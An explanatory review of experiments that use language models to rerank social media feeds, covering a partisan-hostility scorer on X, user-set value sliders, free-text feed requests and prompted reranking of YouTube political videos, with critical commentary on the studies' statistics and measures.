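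GPT-3.5 Turbo then answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, one per variable. One prompt asks whether the post expresses partisan animosity, defined as "dislike for opposing partisans". A post's score is the number of yes answers, and the system flags any post that scores four or more.

The team chose GPT-3.5 Turbo as a compromise between speed and accuracy. To save time, each prompt checks up to ten posts for one variable, so ten political posts need 8 requests instead of 80. If a request takes more than eight seconds, the system treats that variable as absent from every post in the request. The whole process adds about three seconds when someone first opens the feed.

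Each shortcut makes the earlier accuracy test less relevant. Piccardi and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues to show that the scorer matches human judgement, but that test used GPT-4. They also say the classifier agrees with people about as well as trained annotators agree with each other. The headline figures, 0.895 among the annotators and 0.75 between the model and the annotators, don't obviously support this, although they are different statistics. With ten posts in one prompt, a post's neighbours could affect its score, as in listwise scoring. The server reuses stored scores, so one odd score would affect every later participant who received that post. Timeouts cause errors in only one direction, by letting hostile posts through.

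### Two trials in opposite directions

The researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They randomly assigned participants to one of two parallel trials, and within each trial to a treatment or a control group. Each trial began with a three-day baseline, and the treatment groups then had altered feeds for seven days. Before any change, about 32% of the posts people viewed were political. About a third of those were flagged, or 10.6% of all posts viewed.

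In the reduced-exposure trial, the system moved each flagged post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places. People could still reach it by scrolling far enough. Jia, who also worked on this study, told Northeastern University that possible censorship concerns were why the team didn't remove any posts.

The increased-exposure trial needed extra hostile posts, but the researchers didn't have access to all the posts on X, so they used ones that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants of the same political leaning. The system picked one at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts and inserted it at a random position. Participants in this trial therefore saw more hostility from their own side toward the other.

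The team measured the effect by asking people how warm they felt towards the other party, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They asked in a survey the day after the trial and in occasional short surveys inside the feed, which looked like posts with a yellow background. The table shows effects as differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

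| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the study | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts moved, per person per day | 85.4 down | 10.9 up |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, day after the trial | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
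| Sadness, within the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer flagged posts and colder when they saw more. The published article likewise reports shifts of more than two points, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Anger and sadness changed in the surveys inside the feed, but the groups did not differ significantly when the researchers asked afterwards how often people had felt these emotions on social media that week.

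### Why the thermometer matters

The 91.2% fall in exposure is weak evidence that the scorer works, because the system pushed down whatever the model flagged and then counted flagged posts. Even a model that flagged posts at random would have produced a large fall. The warmth ratings are much better evidence because they came from participants, not from the model. It is hard to see how pushing down the wrong posts would have made people feel warmer towards the other party.

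Participants could also have skewed the result by guessing the study's purpose and answering to please the researchers. This seems unlikely, since about 74% said the extension had not affected their experience. The researchers also trained a program to guess from participants' comments whether they were in a treatment or control group, and it did about as well as chance.

The trials don't show which feature of the flagged posts mattered. Every post that the system pushed down was political, so the treated feeds also contained less politics. If the rest of the feed stayed the same, the political share fell from 32% to about 24%. Pushing down random political posts might also have made people feel warmer, but neither trial tested this. The prepared feed used by Jia and colleagues helps separate the effect of hostility from that of political content, because every post in it was political. Moving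 hostile posts to the bottom changed only the order, and animosity still fell.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that people who saw a larger share of posts with partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased treatment of facts ended up colder towards the other party. But the researchers did not randomise exposure to each kind of post separately, so some other difference between these people's feeds could explain the pattern.

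The trials are evidence about hostility rather than support for democracy. The researchers also surveyed people on the other seven attitudes, including support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices, and none changed significantly in either trial after correction for the number of tests.

### How large and how certain

Both intervals for the day after the trial come close to zero. The estimates in the table leave out people who never answered the relevant survey inside the feed. With all 1,256 people who completed the study, the day-after effects shrink to +1.87 (0.05 to 3.69) and −2.24 (−4.40 to −0.08). Either trial alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing because they used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. The difference between the two effects in the table is about 4.6 degrees, with an interval of roughly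 1.6 to 7.6.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. The team chose sample sizes that would give a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. Detecting a 2-degree effect that reliably requires a margin of error of about 1.1 degrees, but the margin in the reduced-exposure trial was almost 2. At that margin, a true effect of 2 degrees would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Estimates that barely reach significance in such a study tend to be too large, so the true effects may well be smaller.

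The two effects are also oddly similar. One trial removed nine tenths of the flagged posts from view and the other added less than a quarter, yet both moved warmth by a little over two degrees. The inserted posts were among the highest-scoring available, so each may have had more influence than an ordinary flagged post. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the intervals are wide.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects to about 3 years of rising partisan dislike in the United States in the reduced-exposure trial and 3.6 years in the other. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, repeats the comparison in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) and calls the shift meaningful. The comparison implies a rise of about 0.7 degrees a year, so the interval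 for reduced exposure runs from less than three months to almost six years. It gives a sense of scale, but it matches a lasting change in a whole population with a difference measured one day after a week of treatment, so it does not mean that a week of reranking undid three years of polarisation.

These results seem to differ from those of Guess and colleagues, who found no significant change in attitudes after three months of chronological feeds. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the new study challenges the older one. Quattrociocchi thinks the two can be reconciled, because interventions that change whose posts people see often have little effect, while the new study's intervention targeted animosity itself. His reading fits the evidence better, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects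 could offset each other.

### What happens to engagement

A platform is more likely to adopt such a scorer if it doesn't reduce engagement much. The preprint reports no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes, reposts, replies or new posts, and concludes that any effect is probably small. But the researchers chose the sample size to detect changes in warmth, and engagement varies greatly from person to person.

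In the reduced-exposure trial, the treatment group spent 42.2 minutes a day on X and the control group 46.8, a gap of almost 10% that was not significant. After adjustment for people's earlier behaviour, the share of viewed posts that they liked fell by 0.29 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.4. The starting rate was 4.73%, so the data are compatible with the rate falling by about a fifth. YouTube's experiment with tabloid-style videos could detect a 0.5% loss in watch time. A company with that kind of data would not conclude from this study that reducing exposure leaves engagement intact.

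The figures don't clearly show a loss either. Time on X was also lower in the treatment group that saw more hostile posts (41.3 minutes against 44.4), which is hard to explain if hostility keeps people scrolling. The public data archive for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* also records how many posts people viewed and their total likes and reposts. Those totals matter because people can like the same share of posts while viewing fewer of them.

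The evidence on whether hostile posts get more engagement is also mixed. Before the trials changed their feeds, participants liked 5.07% of the political posts they viewed and 4.29% of the others. Among political posts, however, they liked flagged posts less often than the rest (4.6% against 5.23%). This comparison covers likes and reposts but not replies, which hostile posts might attract more of and which X's published formula weights far more heavily than likes. Gayo Avello reads the published article as linking problematic content to greater engagement, which would give platforms a strong reason not to act.

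### Beyond one week in one summer

The experts whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted praised the method but noted its narrow setting. The trials ran during a heated election campaign, among people who used X in a desktop browser and were willing to install an extension. About two thirds of those who finished were Democrats. Gayo Avello added that nobody knows how long the effects last or whether they influence voting.

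Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and give two partial answers. They deliberately chose people with political feeds because the treatment could hardly affect anyone else. They also say that a platform would apply the ranking continuously, so the effect would not need to last after the ranking stopped. This addresses fading after the treatment ends, but people might get used to a calmer feed, and authors might learn to write hostile posts that the model does not flag. The experiment reranked the feeds of only about 600 people for seven days, so authors on X had no reason to change what they wrote.

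*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives some indirect evidence about longer periods. The researchers altered rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months in 2024 and found that affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. They consider this change small but important, partly because it points the same way as the result of Piccardi and colleagues. The experiment used different ranking methods, so it does not show how this scorer would perform over six months, but it does suggest that a gain in the first week may not keep growing.

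### Four out of eight

With a cut-off at four yes answers, disagreement over a single answer can move a post a long way. A post in fifth place with three yes answers stays where it is, but one more yes would send it down 200 places. In the experiment, such errors mostly weakened the treatment, because hostile posts that the model missed stayed in the treated feeds. This made the groups more alike and probably reduced the measured effect. The author of a wrongly demoted post also loses audience, but the trials measured only the effects on readers.

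Counting the variables equally also produces odd results. In the posts that X recommended to participants, animosity, distrust, social distance and biased treatment of facts tended to occur together, and those four are enough to flag a post. Support for undemocratic practices, for violence and for undemocratic candidates formed another group, but those three alone are not enough. A rude, one-sided post can therefore be flagged without containing anything against democracy, while a polite post in favour of political violence may not be. The prompt for biased treatment of facts is especially broad because it describes such messages as ones that may discuss a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which is true of most political opinions.

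It therefore matters who writes the definitions. The prompts count challenging the legitimacy of election results as an undemocratic practice, but Americans disagree about when such a challenge is justified. The scorer flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. The gap could come from what people post, the definitions, or a political leaning in GPT-3.5, and the trials were not designed to distinguish these explanations. Piccardi and colleagues call the approach bipartisan because its effect on readers did not differ detectably by party, but the scorer could still treat Republican and Democratic authors differently.

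Jia and colleagues present democratic attitudes as one of many possible values and suggest that the public could help choose the others. The team has released the code for the reranking tool, according to Stanford University (2025), so other researchers can test a different definition on X without the company's permission.

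## Ranking feeds by values that users choose

Researchers chose the aim of the partisan hostility scorer, and readers had no say in it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for X that lets users set the aim. A language model rates every post on a fixed list of human values, and each user decides how much each value should count.

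### Nineteen values, nineteen sliders

The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values is meant to cover motives that people in every culture recognise. The current version has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, share a motivation, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and power, tend to conflict.

For each post, GPT-4o receives the text, images and link descriptions, along with definitions of all 19 values and two example posts that the researchers rated by hand. It rates the post on each value with a whole number from 0 (does not reflect the value) to 6 (reflects it strongly). Opposition to a value also counts as 0, so a post attacking tradition and a post about the weather get the same rating for tradition. A user who wants more tradition therefore can't use the tradition slider to rank the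 post attacking it below the one about the weather.

Each slider runs from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), in steps of 0.25. The score of post i for user u is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = v₁(u) × r₁(i) + v₂(u) × r₂(i) + … + v₁₉(u) × r₁₉(i)

Here r₁(i) is the model's rating of the post for the first value, and v₁(u) is the weight the user gives that value. Unlike Bernstein and colleagues' formula, this one has no engagement term. Engagement still affects the feed, because X's ranking supplies the candidate posts and breaks ties in score.

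The paper imagines two users, Jeanne and Jeff, with opposite priorities, and separately prints the model's ratings of some real posts. In one of these posts, the author credits a series of managers with a promotion to vice-president at Amazon. Combining the two gives these scores:

| Value | Model's rating | Jeanne's weight | Adds | Jeff's weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 6 | −1 | −6 | 1 | 6 |
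| Power | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wealth | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Caring, responsibility, equality | 0 each | 1 each | 0 | −1 each | 0 |
| Six other values | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **−9** | | **9** |

The post goes near the top of Jeff's feed and near the bottom of Jeanne's. If Jeanne decides she does want to hear about colleagues' successes and moves achievement to 0.5, the post's score rises to 0. It then ties with every post that expresses none of the values she has set.

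Because the ratings are added together, a post rated only 2 on each of four values that a user fully wants ranks above a post rated 6 on just one of them. In the second experiment below, reranking raised the average strength of all 19 values, which suggests that the sum favours posts that express many values in general.

### Whose reading of a post?

The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of about 4,500 posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had collected the human ratings from 1,079 Americans, who first completed a short training and passed a test. GPT-4o's rating was on average 0.95 points from the mean human rating, while a single person's rating was 1.07 points from the mean of the other raters. By this measure, the model estimates the average opinion slightly better than one person does.

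Epstein and colleagues got a less favourable result with another measure, Spearman's rho, which they used to compare how two raters ranked the values in each post by strength. The average was 0.20 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o working without examples. They consider rho very conservative here, since most ratings are 0 and one small change can shift many ranks, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than their size. The model matched an individual's judgement less well than a random other person did.

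Both results can hold because averaging removes personal quirks, so a model can be close to the average while differing from each person. But a personal feed should reflect its user's judgement. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed equality and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict how they rated posts for it. Annotators who rated antidemocratic attitudes in the study by Jia and colleagues agreed far more closely, although that study measured agreement with a different statistic.

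One remedy is to learn how each user reads posts. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 600 posts with high agreement, which raised rho to 0.29. They then adjusted its ratings using each person's answers to 25 test questions, which raised rho to 0.33. The feeds in the experiments below used the ordinary model without this adjustment.

To sort a feed by caring, the model must put different posts in the right order on that one value. Neither measure quite tests this. The average error can be low simply because few posts express caring, and rho, as used here, compares values within a post.

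### Picking out one's own feed

In the first experiment, 141 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, then answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts, drawn from the same pool of about 270. One feed used X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value the participant had rated highly. The researchers named and defined the value and asked which feed reflected it more.

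Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, where guessing would give 50%. About 37% got all four rounds right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. The table shows the results for each value next to the rating errors, using the plainer names the researchers wrote for users.

| Value | One person's error | GPT-4o's error | Correct choices | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thoughts | 1.06 | 1.06 | 72.6% | 84 |
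| Independent actions | 1.08 | 1.08 | 62.0% | 71 |
| Novelty | 0.93 | 1.05 | 66.7% | 18 |
| Pleasure | 1.23 | 1.02 | 69.2% | 39 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 | 86.7% | 30 |
| Power | 0.63 | 0.60 | 100% | 4 |
| Wealth | 0.69 | 0.53 | 62.5% | 8 |
| Reputation | 1.17 | 0.99 | 80.0% | 20 |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 | 69.4% | 36 |
| Societal security | 1.10 | 0.96 | 75.6% | 45 |
| Tradition | 1.05 | 0.80 | 82.4% | 17 |
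| Lawfulness | 1.05 | 0.83 | 93.8% | 16 |
| Respect | 0.94 | 0.90 | 47.1% | 17 |
| Humility | 1.53 | 1.41 | 86.7% | 15 |
| Responsibility | 1.49 | 1.26 | 79.3% | 29 |
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.31 | 89.7% | 39 |
| Equality | 1.38 | 1.16 | 89.1% | 55 |
| Connection to nature | 0.76 | 0.59 | 90.0% | 10 |
| Tolerance | 1.20 | 0.95 | 81.8% | 11 |

(The paper's text differs from its tables in two places. It lists pleasure instead of personal security among the three values on which the model did worse than a person, and it gives 100% for connection to nature.)

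Respect, which the researchers define as avoiding upsetting or harming other people, did no better than guessing. One printed example may help explain why. GPT-4o gave a respect score of 2 to a post that accused an Olympic swimmer of doping, and that score seems inconsistent with the definition.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 250 people one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants watched their feed change as they moved the sliders, then tried to pick out the feed ranked by their settings in four rounds of new posts.

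| Sliders moved | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One | 72.6% |
| More than one | 61.5% |
| All participants | 63.4% |

Assuming participants guessed at random when they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they recognised their own feed in about 45% of rounds with one value and 23% with several. Recognition fell when a second value was added, then levelled off. Participants who could move all 19 sliders still chose correctly 61.0% of the time, including correct guesses.

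The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The planned test found no significant steady decline with each extra slider (p = 0.14). The researchers compared one slider with several only after seeing the data (p = 0.02). However, they had seen the same drop in a pilot with 150 people, and comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a similar result.

### What recognition leaves out

People can recognise their feed only if the model's ratings are roughly right, users understand the value's name, and the pool contains suitable posts, so the test checks all three at once. But it doesn't measure whether people are better off with the feed, since someone can correctly identify the feed with more posts expressing equality and still find it tiresome to read.

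How easily people recognise a value also depends on how much the two feeds differ. Caring was among the easiest values to recognise, although human raters disagreed about it more than about any other value. Pleasure and novelty were harder to recognise. GPT-4o found these two values most strongly in X's own feed, so ranking by them may have changed the feed less, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest.

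A follow-up with 69 people replaced X's order with a random one. Participants picked out their own feed in 71.1% of rounds with one slider and 69.4% with all 19, so they were doing more than spotting the feed that looked unlike X's. The drop in accuracy from one slider to 19 also nearly disappeared. The earlier difficulty may therefore have come partly from the comparison with X's feed, but these groups were small.

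The questionnaire in the first experiment is itself a proxy, because it measures what matters to people in life, which may differ from what they want to read on X. Among the 47 people in the second experiment who could use every slider, questionnaire scores and slider settings were loosely correlated, with an average correlation of 0.39.

Interviews with 13 other people suggest some reasons. One person valued nature but turned that slider down, because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". A system that took its weights from the questionnaire would have shown this person more of the posts they were trying to avoid. Another person turned up the achievement slider to get more posts about AI. The slider settings are a proxy too, because they reflect people's interests and their guesses about what X contains as well as their values.

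### A tau of 0.06

For 188 feeds made with all the sliders available, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of the posts with X's order for the same posts. The mean Kendall's tau was 0.06, so the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Tau ranged from −0.57 to 0.67 across feeds, but the standard deviation was 0.14, so most values were close to zero.

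The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low tau alone can't support this, since a random shuffle would also have a tau of about zero, and errors in the model's ratings push tau towards zero too. A low tau shows that the sliders change the order greatly, but only the recognition results show that the new order is related to the settings. Even the slight agreement between the new order and X's could come from ties, where the system keeps X's order.

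They also report that reranked feeds contained more selflessness and openness to change. But they used GPT-4o's ratings both to sort the posts and to measure the change, as was the case with the 91.2% fall in exposure in the hostility experiment.

### A library of 78 values

A list of nineteen values leaves out others, such as humour and accuracy. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 145 values from six lists, three from psychology and three from research on social media and recommender systems. They dropped values that a model could not judge from a single post, leaving 111, and merged those that tended to occur in the same posts, leaving 78. The merging relied on the model's labels, so two values may have been merged because the model could not tell them apart.

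A browser extension reorders the user's X feed with the same kind of weighted sum, but GPT-4o-mini rates each chosen value only as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). Reranking takes five to ten seconds. For 12 of the original values, the researchers had five people rate 30 posts each. The model was right about whether a value was present in 81.2% of cases, and its accuracy for individual values ranged from 68.8% to 100%. As with the Schwartz values, its ratings differed from the human average by less than a single person's did (0.45 against 0.61 points). This check covers only a small part of the library.

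A longer list lets users be more specific. In an experiment with 257 people, equality got an average weight of 0.50 from those who had only one of the six lists and 0.07 from those who had the full library. Kolluri and colleagues think narrower values such as "broadminded" and "care, compassion, empathy" may have replaced it. In a separate study, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library.

But people with the full library set weights on about 38 values, roughly half of it. In the Schwartz experiment, moving even a second slider made a feed harder to recognise. So users may enjoy having 38 settings without being able to tell whether the system follows them.

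### Requests in the user's own words

With any fixed list of values, someone who wants "posts that are funny and witty but not mean" has to find sliders that come close. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets people describe a whole feed in plain language on Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to build feeds.

GPT-4o turns the description into suggested sources and short instructions about what to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. GPT-4o then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those instructions, and the system removes posts that score 0. The system ranks the rest separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three rankings with weights that depend on a style the user picks. Unlike the two slider systems, which can only reorder what X has already selected, Bonsai collects its own candidates, so it can find posts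 that the user's existing feed would never have contained.

Seven annotators judged 420 posts from 14 Bonsai feeds against the users' instructions. They rated 70% relevant or better and 16% irrelevant, and said 7% should have been excluded. An eighth annotator largely agreed with them (kappa 0.77), probably because it is easier to judge whether a post fits a concrete instruction than whether it expresses humility. The annotators judged only posts that made it into a feed, so their ratings don't measure how many relevant posts Bonsai missed. They also judged posts against what users wrote, which may differ slightly from what users wanted.

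Fifteen people, nearly all academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. In interviews, they said they found new material and avoided irrelevant or toxic posts, but that Bonsai took more work than they were used to. The study had no comparison group.

Free text takes a lot of computation because the old scores can't be reused for a new request. In the Schwartz system, a platform could store each post's 19 ratings and would only have to add them up again when a user moved a slider. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, reduce the computation for free text by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They had the language model Llama 3.1 70B produce 220,000 examples by judging how well films matched requests that another model had written. They then trained two smaller models on these examples, one for requests and one for films, which work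 like the paired networks in Instagram's retrieval stage. Each model produces a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists gives an estimate of Llama's judgement.

If the films' lists are stored in advance, a new request needs one model run, whereas prompting Llama directly about all 87,000 films in the dataset would need 87,000. The method therefore takes little enough computation to use in retrieval as well as in reranking. The ranking combines the estimate, with its own weight, with the usual engagement score, as in the design of Bernstein and colleagues.

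The drawback is that nobody can tell from the numbers why a film scored well. The system also has to return films even when few fit the request. For "Movies with a green ogre", it listed two Shrek films, then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

Carroll and colleagues had 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spend eight minutes with ordinary genre and decade filters and eight minutes with the same filters plus free-text requests. The users rated their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 7 with requests and 4.9 without, and how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. They marked 16% of films as interesting with requests and 14% without, but the difference was not significant.

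The researchers present the method as a way to balance requests with engagement, but this study hardly tested that because they gave the request ranking a weight of 0.995 when they combined the two. If the engagement ranking had the remaining 0.005, a film had to be about 200 places higher in that ranking to make up for being one place lower in the request ranking.

| System | What the user sets | Work after a change of mind | What an outsider can check |
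|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz sliders | 19 weights | Add up stored ratings again | Each post's rating on each value |
| Alexandria | Weights on up to 78 values | Rate posts on any newly chosen values | The same, on a coarser scale |
| Bonsai | Instructions, sources and ranking style | Score posts again | Whether posts fit the instructions |
| CTRL-Rec | A request in any words | One model run for the request | Whether the films fit the request |

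None of the four systems gives a post credit for adding a viewpoint that the rest of the feed lacks. Kolluri and colleagues removed "Diversity of Content" from their library because it can't be judged from a single post, and Carroll and colleagues leave requests for a mix, such as half one kind of post and half another, to future work. Letting users choose values could even narrow their feeds, since values correlate with political leanings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from its usual level in other people's feeds, so that nobody can completely remove an opposing value. Someone would have to set that limit, so users would no longer be the only ones choosing what their feeds are ranked for.

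## Reordering YouTube's political videos under two instructions

A prompt that contains the full list of candidates could help a feed show more than one side, unlike the hostility scorer and the value sliders. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts on political YouTube videos in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They gave language models a person's recent viewing and the videos YouTube suggested next, and had the models rank the suggestions by how well they matched the person's interests. They then repeated the test with two further instructions, to include a range of political viewpoints and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

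The first instruction alone made the rankings more relevant, but on two of the three models it also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up. The added instructions moved those videos down on all three models, but did not make the rankings more politically varied than YouTube's own.

### Viewing histories replayed by bots

The histories come from a panel of American adults. Nielsen, a media measurement company, recorded their desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022, including which videos they opened but not what YouTube suggested beside them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had already reconstructed these suggestions for an earlier study, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They logged automated accounts into YouTube, cleared each account's history, had it watch one person's videos in the original order,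 and recorded up to 30 sidebar suggestions after each video.

The earlier study deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. Only about 1% of the histories in its panel sample were far-right, but 93 of the 125 people in one of its two main experiments had such a history. Bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan on average than those watched by bots that kept to the person's own choices, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. So YouTube's recommender in those years was already a fairly moderate starting point.

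Ghasemian and colleagues split the histories into sessions of ten consecutive videos and set aside the eleventh video for checking relevance. They kept only sessions in which at least five of the ten watched videos, at least five of the 30 candidates, and the eleventh video were about politics or society and had captions. This left 9,848 sessions from 97 people.

The main analysis covers the 5,965 sessions with a right-leaning history, which came from 76 people. The data contained too few left-leaning sessions for stable estimates (only nine people contributed to the far-left group) and little conspiratorial or extreme material from the left. Neighbouring sessions share nine of their ten videos, so they are far from independent. The researchers allowed for this by calculating margins of error from differences between people, so the number of people is a better guide to the study's size than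 the number of sessions.

For each video, the prompt contained only the title and a summary of at most 150 words, based on roughly the first 10 to 12 minutes of speech. The average video lasted about 31 minutes, so the models could have missed a conspiracy theory in the second half of a video.

### The plain prompt and the constrained prompt

Both prompts use listwise scoring. They present the ten watched videos, newest first, then the 30 candidates, and require the model to list every candidate exactly once. The plain prompt tells the model to rank the candidates by how well their content matches the recent history. It does not mention politics.

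The constrained prompt keeps that text and adds two aims. The model should include liberal, centrist and conservative viewpoints "whenever possible", but only legitimate and fact-based ones. It should also avoid promoting content that is conspiratorial, extremist or widely known to contain misinformation. The second aim is stronger. The rules at the end of the prompt apply diversity "among similarly relevant videos", so it is mostly a tie-breaker, but they require the model to rank potentially harmful or conspiratorial videos lower even if they seem related to the user's interests.

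The researchers ran both prompts on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model; GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model; and Qwen3.8, which Qwen describes as the most capable generation of its open models. For comparison, they also ranked the candidates with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They averaged the embeddings of the watched videos, with more weight on recent ones, and sorted the candidates by closeness to that average. This method can't follow instructions, so its ranking reflects similarity alone.

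### Relevance and political side rise together

The table gives the results for right-leaning sessions. The first four columns are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance. Each compares two groups of videos:

- **Relevance:** the candidate most similar to the video the person watched next, against the other candidates.
- **Topic:** candidates on the main topics of the history, against the rest.
- **Same side:** right-leaning candidates, against the rest.
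- **Problematic:** candidates labelled conspiratorial or extremist, against the rest.

Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the top ten, which measures how evenly the videos spread over five categories from far left to far right. It is 0 if all ten fall in one category and 2.32 if each category has two.

| Ranking | Relevance | Topic | Same side | Problematic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
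| YouTube's order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
| Embeddings | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Plain prompt, Sol | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Constrained prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Constrained prompt, Sol | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.55 |
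| Constrained prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

Each AUC in the relevance column corresponds to an average position in the list. With one target among 30 candidates, an AUC of 0.50 means the target is at position 15 or 16 on average. Qwen3.8 with the plain prompt moved it up to about position 11, and embeddings moved it up to about position 10.

Under the plain prompt, all three models also moved right-leaning videos up for right-leaning viewers, and the top ten became less varied. Embeddings did the same, so these effects can occur without any instruction about politics. Ghasemian and colleagues point out that language use and partisanship are correlated, so a method that matches the wording of someone's history will also tend to match its political leaning.

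### Conspiratorial and extreme videos

YouTube's AUC for problematic videos was 0.48, meaning YouTube ranked them very slightly below the others. This fits Hosseinmardi and colleagues' observation that the top sidebar suggestion was a little more moderate than the rest of the sidebar. The plain prompt raised the AUC to 0.61 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 on Qwen3.8. On Sol it was 0.50 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.55), which is not distinguishable from YouTube's.

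Like Kendall's tau, AUC gives no extra weight to the top of the list. The researchers therefore also calculated the share of top positions held by problematic videos, giving higher positions more weight.

| Ranking | Top 5 | Top 10 | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| Plain prompt, Sol | 27% | 25% | 23% |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 35% | 32% | 28% |
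| Constrained prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Constrained prompt, Sol | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Constrained prompt, Qwen3.8 | 15% | 14% | 16% |

Two models raised the problematic share of the top five from a fifth to more than a third, and the constrained prompt cut it to between 10% and 15%. Under the constrained prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a much worse AUC than Qwen3.8 (0.43 against 0.29) but fewer problematic videos in its top five. It apparently kept problematic videos out of the top of the list but left many in the middle, while Qwen3.8 moved most of them far down but left a few near the top. The top five is probably the better measure for a sidebar where people mostly click one of the first few suggestions.

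Under the plain prompt, Sol's AUC of 0.50 suggests that it did not promote problematic videos on average, but it may still have given more of them to people who already watched a lot of them. Sol's 27% in the top five was above YouTube's 20%, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared sessions with more and fewer problematic videos in the history, those videos carried over into the ranking more strongly under Sol than under YouTube's order, and this difference was significant.

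### What the constraints cost

The constrained prompt produced less relevant rankings than the plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini lost nearly all of its gain in relevance over YouTube, while Sol and Qwen3.8 kept a little over a third. All three kept roughly half of their gain in topic match. The constrained rankings were no worse than YouTube's order on either measure. Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is between safety and extra personalisation, and that the constrained rankings still do better than YouTube's.

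This conclusion depends on the meaning of YouTube's 0.50 score, which shows only that YouTube doesn't sort its suggestions by similarity to the next video the person watched. A ranking that ignores similarity will score about 0.50 however good it is in other ways, so almost any method that uses the videos' content will match or beat it.

The researchers could check this in the 106 sessions, about 1% of the total, where the candidates included the video the person watched next. They scored each ranking on the watched video, then on the other candidate most similar to it.

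| Ranking | Video the person watched | Most similar other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Embeddings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Plain prompt | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Constrained prompt | 0.59 | 0.54 |

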